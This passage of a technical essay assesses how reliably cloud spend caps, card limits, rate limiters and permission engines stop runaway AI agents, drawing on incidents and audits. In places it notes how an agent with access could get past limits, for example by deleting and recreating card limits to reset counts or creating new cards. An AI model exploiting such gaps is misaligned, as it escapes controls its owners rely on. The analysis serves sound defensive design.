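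Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an attack on the account of Jesse Davies, an Australian consultant. The attacker found a public web service that Davies had published months earlier and sent more than 60,000 requests through it. The account's spending ceiling was about $1,400 at the start of the night, but Google raised it to at least $20,000 when the attacker's spending crossed the threshold for an upgrade. The bill came to about $18,392, about 13 times the old ceiling but below the new one.

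The runaway spending raised the ceiling that should have stopped it, without any software malfunction, so the same event created the demand and disabled the safeguard. For any account that qualifies for an upgrade before it reaches its ceiling, the ceiling's PFD against fast spending is close to 1. A project cap that the customer sets doesn't have this weakness, because it stays at the chosen amount until somebody changes it. Google later waived the charge, but an analyst cannot count on a waiver as a protection layer.

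### The hard limit that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's spending limits changed from blocking requests to sending alerts and back again within about two years. In May 2024, the programmer Willison quoted the settings page for the new project budgets in *Managing your work in the API platform with Projects*. According to the page, once a project exceeds its monthly amount, "subsequent API requests will be rejected". Willison welcomed this as a way to publish demonstrations without risking bankruptcy.

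In about March 2025, forum advice in *StatusCode* still described a monthly cutoff. A customer later wrote in *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed* that the organization-wide limit had changed from a hard cutoff to an alert without notice. Projects apparently still had limits then, but the user with the $1 test later found that those were gone too. In October 2025, ea016 wrote on Hacker News, in *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings*, that OpenAI had removed the limits a few months earlier.

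The new wording was clear. A post in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* repeats that a budget was now a soft threshold and that requests beyond it would continue. But a user complained in *Pricing page* that OpenAI still promised in its public price list to stop serving requests once a customer reached the budget. In March 2026, PPC Land still reported that OpenAI's caps halted access.

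Users disagree about when the limits stopped working. In the spring 2026 thread about missing buttons, one user said that no hard limit had worked for about a year. Another insisted that limits had stopped several projects only five days earlier, though sometimes a few minutes late, and a third remembered them working. All three could be right if OpenAI withdrew the limits from different customers at different times. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that OpenAI added controls for spend alerts on May 26 and hard limits for organizations and projects on July 22, but it lists no withdrawal that spring.

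| Period | What OpenAI did when spending reached the limit |
|---|---|
| May 2024 to some point in 2025 | Rejected further requests |
| From then until July 2026 | Sent an email and served the requests, at least for many customers |
| Since July 22, 2026 | Rejects requests if the owner has turned on enforcement |

During the alerts-only period, the limit had a PFD of 1 for any affected customer who still relied on it. Every runaway agent would have spent past the limit, however reliably it had worked before. A customer with two runaway loops a year could expect two losses a year, compared with one every five years at a PFD of 0.1. A customer who noticed the change could remove the limit from the analysis and add another safeguard. The user with the $1 test, for example, planned a monitor that would cut off a project's access to models at a threshold.

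Leaving a limit unchecked can also greatly raise its probability of failure on demand. OpenAI's limits were missing for at least about nine months, between October 2025 and July 22, 2026. If a customer set one in May 2024 and had not checked it by early December 2026, about 31 months later, a demand at a random moment in that period would have had at least a 9/31 chance, or 0.29, of occurring with no limit in place. That is almost three times the ceiling of 0.1, even before counting other failures. A monthly test with a $1 project would have revealed the withdrawal after half a month on average and reduced the probability to about 0.016.

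The return in July protects such a customer only if the owner has turned on the enforcement switch described in OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*.

### Caps that block too early

Some users report being blocked before they reached their cap. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a user says that Google blocked a Gemini project for exceeding its ¥20,000 cap when it had used only ¥9,089. The block began on the evening of August 31 (UTC) and was still in place 15 hours later, although Google's caps should reset at the start of each month.

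This failure was safe, but the same fault might be dangerous when a cap is lowered. The user had set the cap more than an hour before posting. If the ¥20,000 replaced a lower amount, Google's checker may still have been applying the old one. In that case, an owner who lowered a cap from ¥20,000 to ¥5,000 to restrain a runaway agent would not have been protected by the new cap until the checker began applying it.

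An OpenAI user reported in *Says hard limit reached despite not being at budget limit* that a billing-limit error had kept an app down for two days, although the account had credit left and had not reached its budget. Other users suggested that the app might be using a key from a different project or account, in which case the mistake would be the user's.

OpenAI has confirmed one fault of this kind. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's notice that it deducted some charges twice from prepaid and pay-as-you-go accounts for about 12 hours on July 1, 2025. Balances turned negative, and OpenAI refused requests from customers who still had money. OpenAI corrected the balances and promised to reimburse customers who had added money to clear the false debt.

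A negative balance therefore does not prove that an agent overspent. The $5 account from April 2026 also had a debt and refused requests, so a similar accounting fault could explain at least part of its $563.88. This is less likely because the user's activity file listed tokens as well as deductions.

*Can't change monthly usage limit* appears to describe a wrongful block, but it is better evidence that a cap worked. A user with about $50 of credit complained that OpenAI had stopped serving requests at a monthly limit of $10, which the user could not raise. The limit held at the amount shown, so the analyst should record a demand and a success. Few successes are reported publicly, because customers have no reason to complain when a cap works as intended.

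### What complaints can and cannot measure

The complaints prove that spending limits do fail and show some of the ways they fail. In six of the ten cases the limit was late or absent, and none of the ten clearly involves a checker that broke and failed open. Such faults aren't necessarily rare, because a user who sees only the bill can hardly tell a broken checker from a slow one.

Seven of the ten complaints state both the limit and the total charged and don't involve a limit that the user set too late. In these, the total was 1.7 to 114 times the limit, but the overruns in money varied much less, from $143 to $1,150, with one of €406.55 in between. This is roughly what the formula for a late cap predicts, since the overrun in it does not depend on the cap. Seven cases with mixed causes cannot confirm the formula, but they suggest recording overruns in money instead of as ratios. One user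 with a $5 limit was charged about 114 times that amount, but the $564 overrun was smaller than the $800 overrun on a project with a $1,000 limit.

The analyst can compare these amounts with the tolerated loss. With a $500 cap and a tolerated loss of $1,000, an overrun of more than $500 is a failure, and three of the seven are that large. With a tolerated loss of $2,000, none of the seven is a failure. These shares apply only to reported overruns. Users in the spring 2026 thread recalled limits that usually stopped projects a few dollars over the cap, and people rarely report overruns that small.

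What complaints cannot give is a failure rate, because neither Google nor OpenAI publishes how often customers reach their caps. Suppose that all ten complaints describe real failures:

| Assumed demands | PFD if users reported every failure | 95% confidence interval | PFD if users reported one failure in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.018 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 to 0.000018 | 0.0002 |

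Random variation could change the estimate by a factor of about two in either direction, while the assumed number of demands changes it by a factor of a thousand. Collecting more complaints would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the number of demands. The share of failures that users report is also unknown. If they report one in 20, the estimate for 1,000 demands exceeds the ceiling of 0.1. The ten cases cover two providers, several kinds of limit and different software versions, so even a correct overall rate might not apply to any particular cap.

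If users reported one failure in 20, the ten complaints represent 200 failures, which would give a PFD of 0.1 over 2,000 demands. Customers of two large providers have probably reached their caps far more than 2,000 times over the years that the complaints cover. The complaints therefore give little reason to think that caps in general have a PFD above 0.1, but without a count of demands, an analyst cannot use them to justify a lower figure.

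A customer can count the demands on its own limits by logging the error codes returned when a limit blocks an agent. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists different codes for a project's hard limit, an organization's hard limit, a ceiling that OpenAI assigned and an empty prepaid balance, so the customer can count the blocks for each separately. It can also compare the recorded spending with the limit each time. The customer also needs to check for months in which spending passed the limit and no code appeared, because a limit that fails completely never returns one.

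## Bank and card limits

Card networks log every payment request they handle, and financial regulators can force a bank to explain a failure in public. The failure rate of card limits should therefore be easier to measure than that of cloud spend caps, because nobody outside a cloud provider knows how many demands there were on its caps. Card limits also matter directly because companies have begun to give payment cards to agents. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes a service that lets a business create a virtual card for each agent and set how much the agent can spend and on what.

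### From purchase to settlement

Suppose an agent orders $75 of supplies. The merchant sends a request through its bank to the card network, which passes it to the issuer, the company that provided the card. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe checks that the business has enough money in the account behind the card, that the card is active and that the spending controls allow the purchase. It can then ask the business's own software, which has two seconds to answer. If everything passes, Stripe approves the purchase and sets the $75 aside, a step called authorization.

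The merchant collects the money later, in a step called capture. This usually happens within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* explains that spending controls don't apply at capture and that the capture of an approved purchase always succeeds. Freezing the card after the approval doesn't stop the payment.

A merchant can collect more than the amount approved. In Stripe's example, a merchant gets approval for $75 and collects $92. If the card had a limit of $80 per purchase, the limit would have worked as designed and the agent would still have spent $12 too much. The business can dispute the extra $17 within 110 days, but that recovers money only after the loss. Cross River, a bank that issues cards for other companies, has the same gap. Its *Velocity controls* states that the bank's limits do not apply to the messages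 merchants use to collect payment.

If every purchase settled 23% above its approved amount, as in Stripe's example, a $500 limit would let through about $613, well below a tolerated loss of $1,000. However, Stripe gives no maximum for the difference. It also lists "force captures", in which a merchant collects payment without asking for approval, and a limit that Stripe checks only at authorization cannot stop these.

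### Stale totals and limits that need no total

To enforce a monthly limit, the issuer must add up the card's earlier charges. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes this addition as "best-effort" and says that it can lag by up to 30 seconds. With a $500 limit and a tolerated loss of $1,000, the agent would have to spend more than $1,000 a minute to exceed the tolerated loss during the lag. The threshold for a Gemini cap with a 10-minute delay was $50 a minute.

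An agent that places many orders at once could still exceed its limit during a 30-second lag. One of Stripe's sample configurations limits spending to $1,000 a month and $100 per purchase. If the agent sends forty $100 orders before any of them is added to the monthly total, Stripe could approve all forty, for $4,000. Without the $100 limit, the agent could send forty $1,000 orders, for $40,000.

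Stripe enforces the limit of $100 per purchase by comparing the requested amount with a fixed number. This check doesn't use a running total that could be out of date, so p(late) is zero for the authorization. But the limit doesn't restrict how many purchases an agent makes, and a looping agent could spend $100 a thousand times. A single-use card prevents repeat purchases, provided that Stripe cancels the card before a second order arrives. The loss on one card with a $100 limit is then at most about $100, plus whatever the merchant adds at capture.

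The account balance also limits spending, because Stripe sets money aside as it approves each purchase. If the business keeps only $2,000 in the account, the forty orders should stop once they total $2,000. The balance and the spending limits depend on the same authorization system, so an analyst should count them as one layer.

Several settings can weaken a card limit without any fault:

- Stripe gives each new card a default limit of $500 a day, but only if the owner sets no limits. An owner who sets only a $40 weekly limit for fast food therefore seems to lose the default for everything else. What remains is a ceiling of $10,000 per purchase.
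- Stripe's daily limits reset at midnight UTC, so an agent with a $500 limit can spend $1,000 within a few minutes around midnight. Cross River counts the previous 24 hours instead, which prevents this.
- Cross River lets cardholders change their own card's limits, and deleting and recreating a limit resets its count. An agent with that access could do the same.
- A business can let an agent create cards and cardholders through Stripe. A limit on one card, or on one cardholder, then does not limit the agent.

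Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) require banks that issue credit cards to approve cash withdrawals that exceed the daily limit they have told the customer by up to 10% or $10, whichever is more. This margin allows for fees and currency conversion, and it makes a stated limit of $500 effectively $550.

The same rules cover purchases that a card's chip approves offline, without contacting the issuer. The issuer has to accept these payments and cannot add them to its running total until it learns of them. An agent that types a card number into a website does not use the chip, so an analyst can ignore these purchases for most agents.

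### When the issuer cannot answer

If an issuer's computers are down, the card network usually decides whether to approve transactions for the issuer, which is called stand-in processing. Mastercard requires issuers to use it, holds them liable for what it approves, and doesn't let them set stand-in limits below Mastercard's defaults. These rules make the system fail partly open, because an issuer generally can't choose to refuse every transaction during an outage.

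The network may not know the card's own limit or balance. Unit's *Card decline for "Exceeds stand in limits"*, a help page from a banking software company, explains that real-time balance checks are impossible during stand-in, so a separate stand-in limit applies. If an agent has $50 left for the month and the stand-in limit is $500, the agent can overspend by $450. Mastercard's *Stand-In Authorisation* describes a partial remedy, in which issuers share each card's spending limit in advance. Some card processors also offer a stricter option when a client's own system doesn't respond. Paymentology's *Stand-in Processing* describes a basic version that refuses every payment and an enhanced version that can approve some.

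Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* describes an even more direct failure, in which Stripe declines a purchase but sometimes cannot get the answer to the network, and the network approves it. Stripe then sets no money aside, but the merchant may still collect. A business that uses its own software to approve or decline purchases faces a similar risk. If the software misses the two-second deadline, Stripe approves or declines the purchase according to a setting, which the owner should set to decline.

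Visa's *Smarter STIP*, which describes a stand-in model launched in October 2020, reports that issuers approve 93% of payments when they are available. The older stand-in rules, which decided payments when issuers were unavailable, approved 67%. During an eight-hour outage at a Canadian processor in February 2019, the older rules refused all 600,000 payments. These rules annoyed cardholders but would have stopped most runaway agents.

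The newer model learns from each issuer's past decisions and matches the issuer's decision more than 95% of the time. A model that approved everything would match it 93% of the time, because the issuer would refuse only 7% of payments. Visa says most of these refusals are for reasons such as an activity limit or a low balance, so the reliability of a limit depends on how often the model refuses the same payments. Visa doesn't publish that figure, but its other numbers allow an estimate.

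If the model agrees with the issuer on exactly 95% of payments, it gets five in every 100 wrong. Visa also reports that the model's approval rate is within about one percentage point of the issuer's on average, so the numbers of wrong approvals and wrong refusals must be nearly equal, and two or three of the five errors are wrong approvals. The issuer would have refused seven of the 100 payments, so the model wrongly approves between 29% and 43% of the payments it should refuse. With 98% agreement, the range would be 7% to 21%.

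This estimate combines averages that may come from different samples, and it covers refusals of every kind. It still suggests that a limit is much weaker during stand-in, even when the model closely matches the issuer's decisions. The newer model, like Google's promised redesign, probably raises f.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Two regulators' reports on Citigroup show in unusual detail how a series of limits handled one demand. On May 2, 2022, a trader at its London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for quantity instead of the field for value, which created an order for $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, traces what happened to the 349 share orders in it:

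| What happened | Orders | Value | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system stopped them | 58 | $248bn | 56% |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7bn | 2% |
| The trading system suspended them after they began | 242 | $163bn | 37% |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn | 6% |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled, partly from orders that the system later suspended. This was a single demand, so the fraction of the mistaken order that was sold, 0.3%, is not a PFD. The firm sold 24 times what the trader intended and lost $48 million, so the controls failed if the tolerated loss was below $48 million.

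Some of the protection was due to luck. The trading system rejected the seven orders because data was missing and some markets were closed for a holiday. The rest of the order went out slowly because the trader had chosen a method that spreads sales over the day.

From 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a group of orders, set at $4 billion by 2022. The bank had not extended this block to its London desk, where it would have stopped all the orders. London blocked individual share orders above $2 billion. Another control, which suspended trading in a share whose price moved too far, caught orders worth only $2.4 billion. Staff had loosened its threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and did not review it for two years.

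The order-entry system also had soft blocks, which a trader could override. It displayed 711 warnings in one window, of which 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all the soft ones at once. Missing market data had already made the mistake harder to see. The system had no price, so it multiplied the quantity by −1, and the value field that the trader checked showed −58 million. The warning about the group's total value had no figure, for the same reason. This is close to a common-cause failure, since missing data both hid the error and weakened the safeguard against it. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final window that showed the correct value of what remained, about $196 billion.

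The human safeguards did worse. A desk covering for absent colleagues received 284 alerts about large orders and escalated none. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large UK banks, describes earlier failures at the same firm. In January 2021, engineers turned off a redundant check, and a software bug disabled a control against duplicate orders. Nobody noticed until May, when the firm sent an exchange about 600 orders a second and generated more than a million in all. The firm's monitors had received no alerts because the disabled control also produced them. In a different system, traders changed a maximum order size about 985 times in roughly a year without the required approval, and 31 of those changes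 raised it.

The PRA's notice also contains figures close to a failure rate. In six internal audits between 2018 and 2020, Citigroup's auditors judged 61% to 88% of the controls they examined to be effective, so 12% to 39% had some defect in design or operation. A defective control may still work on a given demand, and many of the tested controls were manual. Citigroup is also unlikely to be typical, because regulators fined it for poor controls. Even so, the audits suggest that an assumed p(absent) of 0.05 is optimistic for a limit that nobody has checked.

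### Withdrawals beyond the balance

At Commercial Bank of Ethiopia, a fault let customers take out more than they had for about five hours one night in March 2024. Shega (2024) reports that 25,761 accounts made 238,000 transactions and that customers took 800 million birr, or about $14 million according to VOA (2024). The average transaction was about 3,400 birr, and the largest was 304,000. Fana Broadcasting Corporate's *Central bank says disruption of CBE digital banking service occurred* (2024) reports that the central bank linked the disruption to maintenance work.

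The bank's president said the system had been reversing transactions (allAfrica, 2024). If a reversal returned money to an account after the customer had taken the cash, the next withdrawal would have passed the balance check too.

If this were the bank's only such fault in a year, the check was not working for 307 of 525,600 minutes, which gives D = 0.0006. Using k = 1 would badly understate the risk, because the fault itself led to more demands. Customers who found they could withdraw too much had a reason to do it again and tell their friends. An agent that keeps retrying a declined payment would also get it through during such a fault, even if nobody told it about the fault.

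The bank recovered 78% of the money within two weeks. It could identify the customers and publish the names of those who didn't pay. An agent's owner is in a weaker position to recover money from a merchant that has already delivered what the agent ordered.

Bank of Ireland's failure in August 2023 involved a smaller sum for each customer. The Law Society of Ireland's *BoI services working again after outage* (2023) reports that the bank's app and website went down while cards and cash machines kept working. Some customers could then withdraw money they did not have, up to €500 by card according to Grantham-Philips (2023). Business Post's *Bank of Ireland had 'no role' in sending gardaí to ATMs* reports that customers could transfer up to €1,000 they did not have.

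Stand-in processing would produce a flat allowance that ignores the balance. The Independent's *Central Bank of Ireland seeks 'full account of what happened' after glitch* quotes a statement in which the bank blamed only "a technical issue". Whatever the cause, a fallback limit seems to have kept each loss small. The combined protection held for a tolerated loss of €2,000, even if a customer used both routes, but failed for a tolerated loss of €100.

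The bank later charged the withdrawals to the customers' accounts (Fortune, 2023). An owner whose agent overspends during such a fault can expect to be charged too, because the bank's error does not cancel the debt.

### What regulators learn

Regulators require limits more strictly in share trading than in most other businesses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to use automatic controls that reject orders above preset credit and size thresholds before the orders reach an exchange. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. Brokers keep the results in their own records, which examiners can read. An outside analyst therefore knows that a limit should exist and should have been reviewed, but not how often it has failed.

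UK rules similarly require trading firms to have suitable limits and to test them fully. Citigroup was subject to those rules when its London desk lacked the most important limit. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's controls since 2018, but the detailed account was not published until May 2024, two years after the mistaken order. A legal duty to have a limit therefore doesn't justify assuming a low p(absent).

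Incident reporting covers more firms. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial companies to report major technology incidents to their regulators, and it provides for anonymous yearly summaries of these incidents. In the UK, firms must tell the FCA about serious incidents, and a specific rule requires payment companies to report major operational and security incidents.

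The EU's rules classify an incident as major based on factors such as the number of clients affected, its duration and its cost. A fault like the one in Ethiopia would probably qualify, but a single agent spending $9,000 past its card limit would not. A yearly total would help an analyst only if it separated wrongly approved payments from failed payments, and even then it would lack a count of demands.

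### Whether banking yields a rate

Individual failures are better documented in banking than in cloud services. The FCA could trace each of Citigroup's 349 orders to the point where it stopped, while Google has not said how long its quota check stayed off after the June 2025 outage. But regulators investigated Citigroup because something had gone badly wrong, and their notices don't include the number of other oversized orders that the same controls blocked, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them.

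The card networks' performance figures mostly measure failures to approve payments, rather than failures to enforce limits. Mastercard calculates an issuer's "failure rate" for cash machines and some debit purchases as the share of transactions declined because the issuer was unavailable, malfunctioning or too slow. The rate doesn't count payments that the issuer approved but should have refused. Mastercard considers a rate above 2% for two months in a row substandard, and fines start at $15,000. For credit cards at cash machines, it also requires issuers to approve at least 70% of requests and to refuse no more than 9% for exceeding a limit.

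Visa's figures allow a rough estimate for stand-in alone. Visa counts 101 million transactions a year during issuer outages and handles well over 100 billion a year, so stand-in decides fewer than one in a thousand. If the newer model wrongly approves up to 43% of the payments that it should refuse, p(open) is at most about 0.001 × 0.43, or 0.0004, when demands arrive at random. If outages make demands ten times as likely, this bound rises to about 0.004. Both estimates are far below 0.1, but they average over thousands of issuers and leave out missing limits, stale totals and larger amounts at capture.

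A business can replace that average with its own count. Fiserv's *Stand-in Details* lists codes in card responses that show whether the issuer or a stand-in system made the decision. Stripe marks a request as "network_fallback" when Stripe timed out or hit an error in answering the network. If 20 of an agent's 10,000 requests carry that mark, p(open) is about 0.002. This assumes that over-limit requests are no more likely than others to be marked and, cautiously, that the network approves every marked request. The same records show the approved and collected amounts for each purchase, so the business can also measure how far its merchants' charges usually exceed the limit.

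## What providers measure and auditors check

A business can count limit failures only in its own traffic, but a provider could count the demands on a limit and the failures across all its customers. Few providers have published such data. Cloudflare once released an accuracy figure for its rate limiter, and AWS has described how it checked the software that decides permissions. Outside auditors examine providers' controls, but they work from small samples.

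### Cloudflare's 12,000 errors

Cloudflare's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* (2017), by Desgats, explains how the company's limiter estimated request rates. For a limit per minute, it kept two numbers for each internet address: the count for the current minute and the count for the previous one. It then assumed that the previous minute's requests had arrived evenly. In Desgats's example the limit is 50 a minute, and an address has sent 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The last 60 seconds include 45 seconds of the previous minute, so the estimate is

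42 × 45/60 + 18 = 49.5

and the limiter still lets the address through. The estimate goes wrong when requests come in bursts. If all 42 arrived in the last 45 seconds of the previous minute, the true total is 60, which is 10 over the limit.

Cloudflare analyzed 400 million requests from 270,000 sources. The estimated rate differed from the real rate by 6% on average, and the limiter wrongly allowed or limited 0.003% of requests (12,000).

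An analyst cannot use 0.003% as a PFD, because Cloudflare divided by all requests. Most of the 400 million presumably stayed within their limits and so placed no demand on the limiter. A PFD would divide the wrongly allowed requests by the requests that were over a limit, and Cloudflare published neither number. The 12,000 also include requests that the limiter wrongly blocked, which are safe failures. The answer depends almost entirely on what the analyst assumes:

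| Assumed requests over a limit | PFD if the limiter wrongly allowed all 12,000 | PFD if it wrongly allowed half |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million (10% of the total) | 0.0003 | 0.00015 |
| 40,000 (0.01% of the total) | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Cloudflare's results by source are more useful. The limiter failed to block three sources whose traffic was above the threshold, and it blocked none that were below it. If each source that exceeds its threshold counts as one demand, the analyst has three dangerous failures and lacks only the number of demands to calculate the PFD. The PFD would be 0.001 with 3,000 such sources and 0.1 with 30. All three sources were less than 15% over the threshold, so an analyst who could tolerate a 20% excess would count no failures.

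Desgats presents these results as evidence for the estimating method. The servers also updated the counts in the background, as the Workers limiter does, and he does not say whether the resulting delay caused any of the 12,000 errors.

### What has changed since 2017

The figure dates from June 2017 and describes a product that Cloudflare has replaced. According to Cloudflare's *Rate limiting (previous version) upgrade*, the company has moved all the old rules to a new version and stopped supporting the old API on June 15, 2025. The 2017 limiter counted requests by IP address, and the current one can also count by API key on some plans. Counting by key suits an agent better because an agent may use many addresses.

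Cloudflare publishes warnings about the new version instead of an error rate. It says that the rules are not designed to let through a precise number of requests and that the counts may lag by up to a few seconds. Cloudflare's *Troubleshoot rate limiting rules*, updated in August 2026, adds that the limiter fails open when the servers are overloaded, with "no customer-visible signal". Customers therefore cannot count these failures, whereas Stripe marks the card payments that a network decided in its place. Cloudflare is better placed to count the limiter's failures, but its notice about miscounted requests in April 2026 gave no numbers.

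Some settings also stop the counter even when nothing has malfunctioned. A customer can write a rule that applies to one hostname and then have Cloudflare rewrite the hostname on the way to the customer's server. In some configurations Cloudflare counts the request only after the rewrite, so the rule matches but the count never rises, and the limit has a PFD of 1. Large customers can also limit requests by complexity, using a score from 1 to 1,000,000 that their own server assigns to each request. Cloudflare's *Request rate calculation* explains that a score outside this range does not update the counter, so a request with a score of 2,000,000 would add nothing to the total.

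AWS suggests a web firewall to customers who cannot rely on API Gateway's quotas, but its *Rate-based rule caveats* warns that the firewall may also let requests arrive too fast for up to several minutes before detecting them. If detection takes three minutes, an agent sending 1,000 requests a minute gets 3,000 through, even if its limit is 100.

### AWS's proof about permissions

The evidence for AWS's permission checks is much stronger. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes the engine that allows or denies requests to more than 200 AWS services, about a billion times a second. The engine checks each request against customers' policies about who may do what. It denies anything that no policy allows, and an explicit denial overrides any permission.

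Over four years AWS replaced its old engine with one that it could check mathematically. The engineers wrote a specification, an exact description of the right answer for any set of policies and any request. They wrote a fast program and used proof-checking software to show that it always gives the answer in the specification. Unlike testing, this proof covers every possible input. They also proved 52 statements about the specification, including the rule about explicit denials.

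A program can match its specification and still be wrong if the specification is wrong. The team therefore compared the new engine with the old one, whose behavior customers already relied on. Laboratory tests found 13 differences in an early version. During 2023 AWS ran the new engine in "shadow" mode, answering real requests without affecting anyone, first on 0.1% of the samples and eventually on all of them. This exposed seven more mismatches, all due to errors or gaps in the specification. In one case, the engineers had dropped milliseconds from dates because policy changes take seconds to spread. The old engine kept the milliseconds and sometimes reached a different decision.

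The eighth version agreed with the old engine on all 10¹⁵ requests, about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests a second. AWS switched to the new version in 2024, kept the old engine running in the background for comparison for another month, and again found no differences.

If those requests were a random sample, the engines disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10¹⁵ requests, with 95% confidence. Like Cloudflare's figure, this rate is a fraction of all requests, including those that should be allowed. But even if only one request in a million was forbidden, the bound would be 3 × 10⁻⁹ per demand, which is negligible compared with a ceiling of 0.1. A bigger weakness is that the comparison only measures whether the engines agree, so it would miss any case where the old engine wrongly allowed something and the engineers copied that behavior into the specification.

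The proof also stays current longer than a customer's test, because AWS engineers prove new engine code against the specification before they release it. Customers have to trust AWS to keep doing this.

The proof covers only the decision logic. If an owner mistakenly gives an agent permission to delete a database, the engine will correctly allow the deletion. Such mistakes are easy to make because AWS has several types of policy that affect one another. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for analyzing these policies together.

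The engine can also receive out-of-date policies, which the proof does not cover. If an owner revokes a permission and the change takes five seconds to arrive, an agent that deletes ten records a second will delete 50 more. Each AWS service builds the engine into its own software, and the proof does not show that the service calls the engine for every request, describes the request correctly or refuses the request when the engine is unavailable.

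The proof therefore reduces only p(wrong), one of the five probabilities that make up the PFD. In the earlier invented example, setting p(wrong) to zero lowers the PFD from 0.102 to 0.101. The proof also does not apply to spend caps, which depend on a running total that this engine does not keep.

### What a SOC 2 auditor samples

For most other limits, the best outside evidence a customer can get is a SOC 2 report. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes it as an examination by independent accountants of a company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, sets the criteria. In a "Type 2" report, the auditor samples how each control operated over several months and lists the exceptions.

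Suppose a provider says that a second engineer approves every change to its billing software. The auditor picks 25 changes and finds an approval for each. The true share of unapproved changes could still be as high as 11.3%, with 95% confidence, according to the AICPA table in McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*. These are some of its upper limits:

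| Items sampled | No exceptions | One exception |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.7% |
| 30 | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A clean sample of 25 is thus slightly too small to support a rate of 0.1, and supporting a rate of 0.01 requires a clean sample of about 300. No rule requires samples that large. Auditors use professional judgment to choose the size, based partly on how often the control operates and how risky it is, according to CertPro. The accounting firm Linford & Co says they also consider the tolerable deviation rate, so a control with an exception has not necessarily failed the audit.

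These percentages are not PFDs either. In this example, a deviation is a missing approval. Most unapproved changes probably do no harm, and an approved change may contain the bug that disables a cap. Google released its faulty Service Control code gradually in 2025, so an auditor checking for gradual release would have found no exception.

An auditor who tested a cap directly would get closer to estimating its PFD, but might test it only once, assuming that software treats the same request the same way every time. If the cap works in that one test, the upper limit on its PFD is still 95%.

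A SOC 2 report normally doesn't cover limits that customers set. Fieldguide, a company that sells audit software, explains that the report covers only the provider's side. Auditors call the precautions that a provider expects its customers to take "complementary user entity controls". Secureframe's *What Are Complementary User Entity Controls (CUECs) & Why Do They Matter?* gives examples such as reviewing users' permissions and restricting which internet addresses can connect. Choosing the amount of a spend cap and switching it on are the same kind of task, so the report doesn't help estimate p(absent).

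The audit could cover the provider's own enforcement of the limit, most naturally under processing integrity. But providers can leave that category out, and even if they include it, the auditor tests only the controls the report describes. A customer should search the report for a control that mentions the limit by name and, if there isn't one, give no credit for a clean report.

The provider may also rely on another company's system to enforce the limit. A provider's management may use a "carve-out" for services it buys from others, which leaves those companies' controls out of the examination (AICPA, 2022). For example, a firm that issues payment cards for agents could carve out the processor that checks the card limits.

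The AICPA is revising the criteria. Umesh reports that its October 2026 draft adds points on AI governance, prompt manipulation and automated decisions, among others, and that the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027. None of the listed additions concerns customer-set limits. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reports a companion proposal on how companies describe their systems. It would be useful here if it led providers to state which limits they enforce and how. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the AICPA has also helped create a certification for AI systems and agents themselves. That might eventually help an analyst estimate how often agents go wrong, but it does not measure the limits that stop them.

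### The counts a provider would need to publish

A provider could calculate a PFD from records that it probably already keeps. Its billing records list what each customer spent, and its request logs show when it began refusing requests. By comparing the two, it could find every time spending reached a cap and how far spending went beyond it. A search that started from the billing records rather than the refusals would have caught the Gemini search charges of April 2026.

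Suppose a provider counted 200,000 demands on its spend caps in a year, and spending went more than $500 past the cap in 300 of them. For an analyst with a $500 cap and a tolerated loss of $1,000, the PFD would be 300/200,000, or 0.0015. This figure would cover the checker's faults, wrong decisions and delays for an average customer. The analyst would still have to add p(absent) and p(scope), and allow for agents that spend faster than average.

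For each type of limit, and separately for each major version of the software, the provider would need to publish:

- the number of demands on limits that were switched on, with a burst of retries counted once;
- the number of those demands on which use went past the limit, grouped by the size of the overshoot, so that analysts can apply their own tolerated loss;
- the time from reaching the limit to the first refusal, including the slowest 1% of cases;
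- the number of minutes in which the checking system let requests through unchecked, and the number of demands that arrived in those minutes.

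## Testing a limit deliberately

Until providers publish such counts, a customer can create its own demands on a limit. In a challenge test, the customer deliberately tries to exceed the limit, for example by having a test agent try to spend past a $10 cap or delete a database that its key should not let it touch. In fault injection, an engineer breaks or slows something the limit depends on, such as the store that keeps the running total, and checks whether the limit still holds.

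The two tests measure different parts of the PFD. A challenge test shows whether a limit in its ordinary state refuses an action in time, so it helps estimate p(late), p(wrong) and p(scope). Fault injection shows what share of demands get through while the checker is broken, so it helps estimate p(open).

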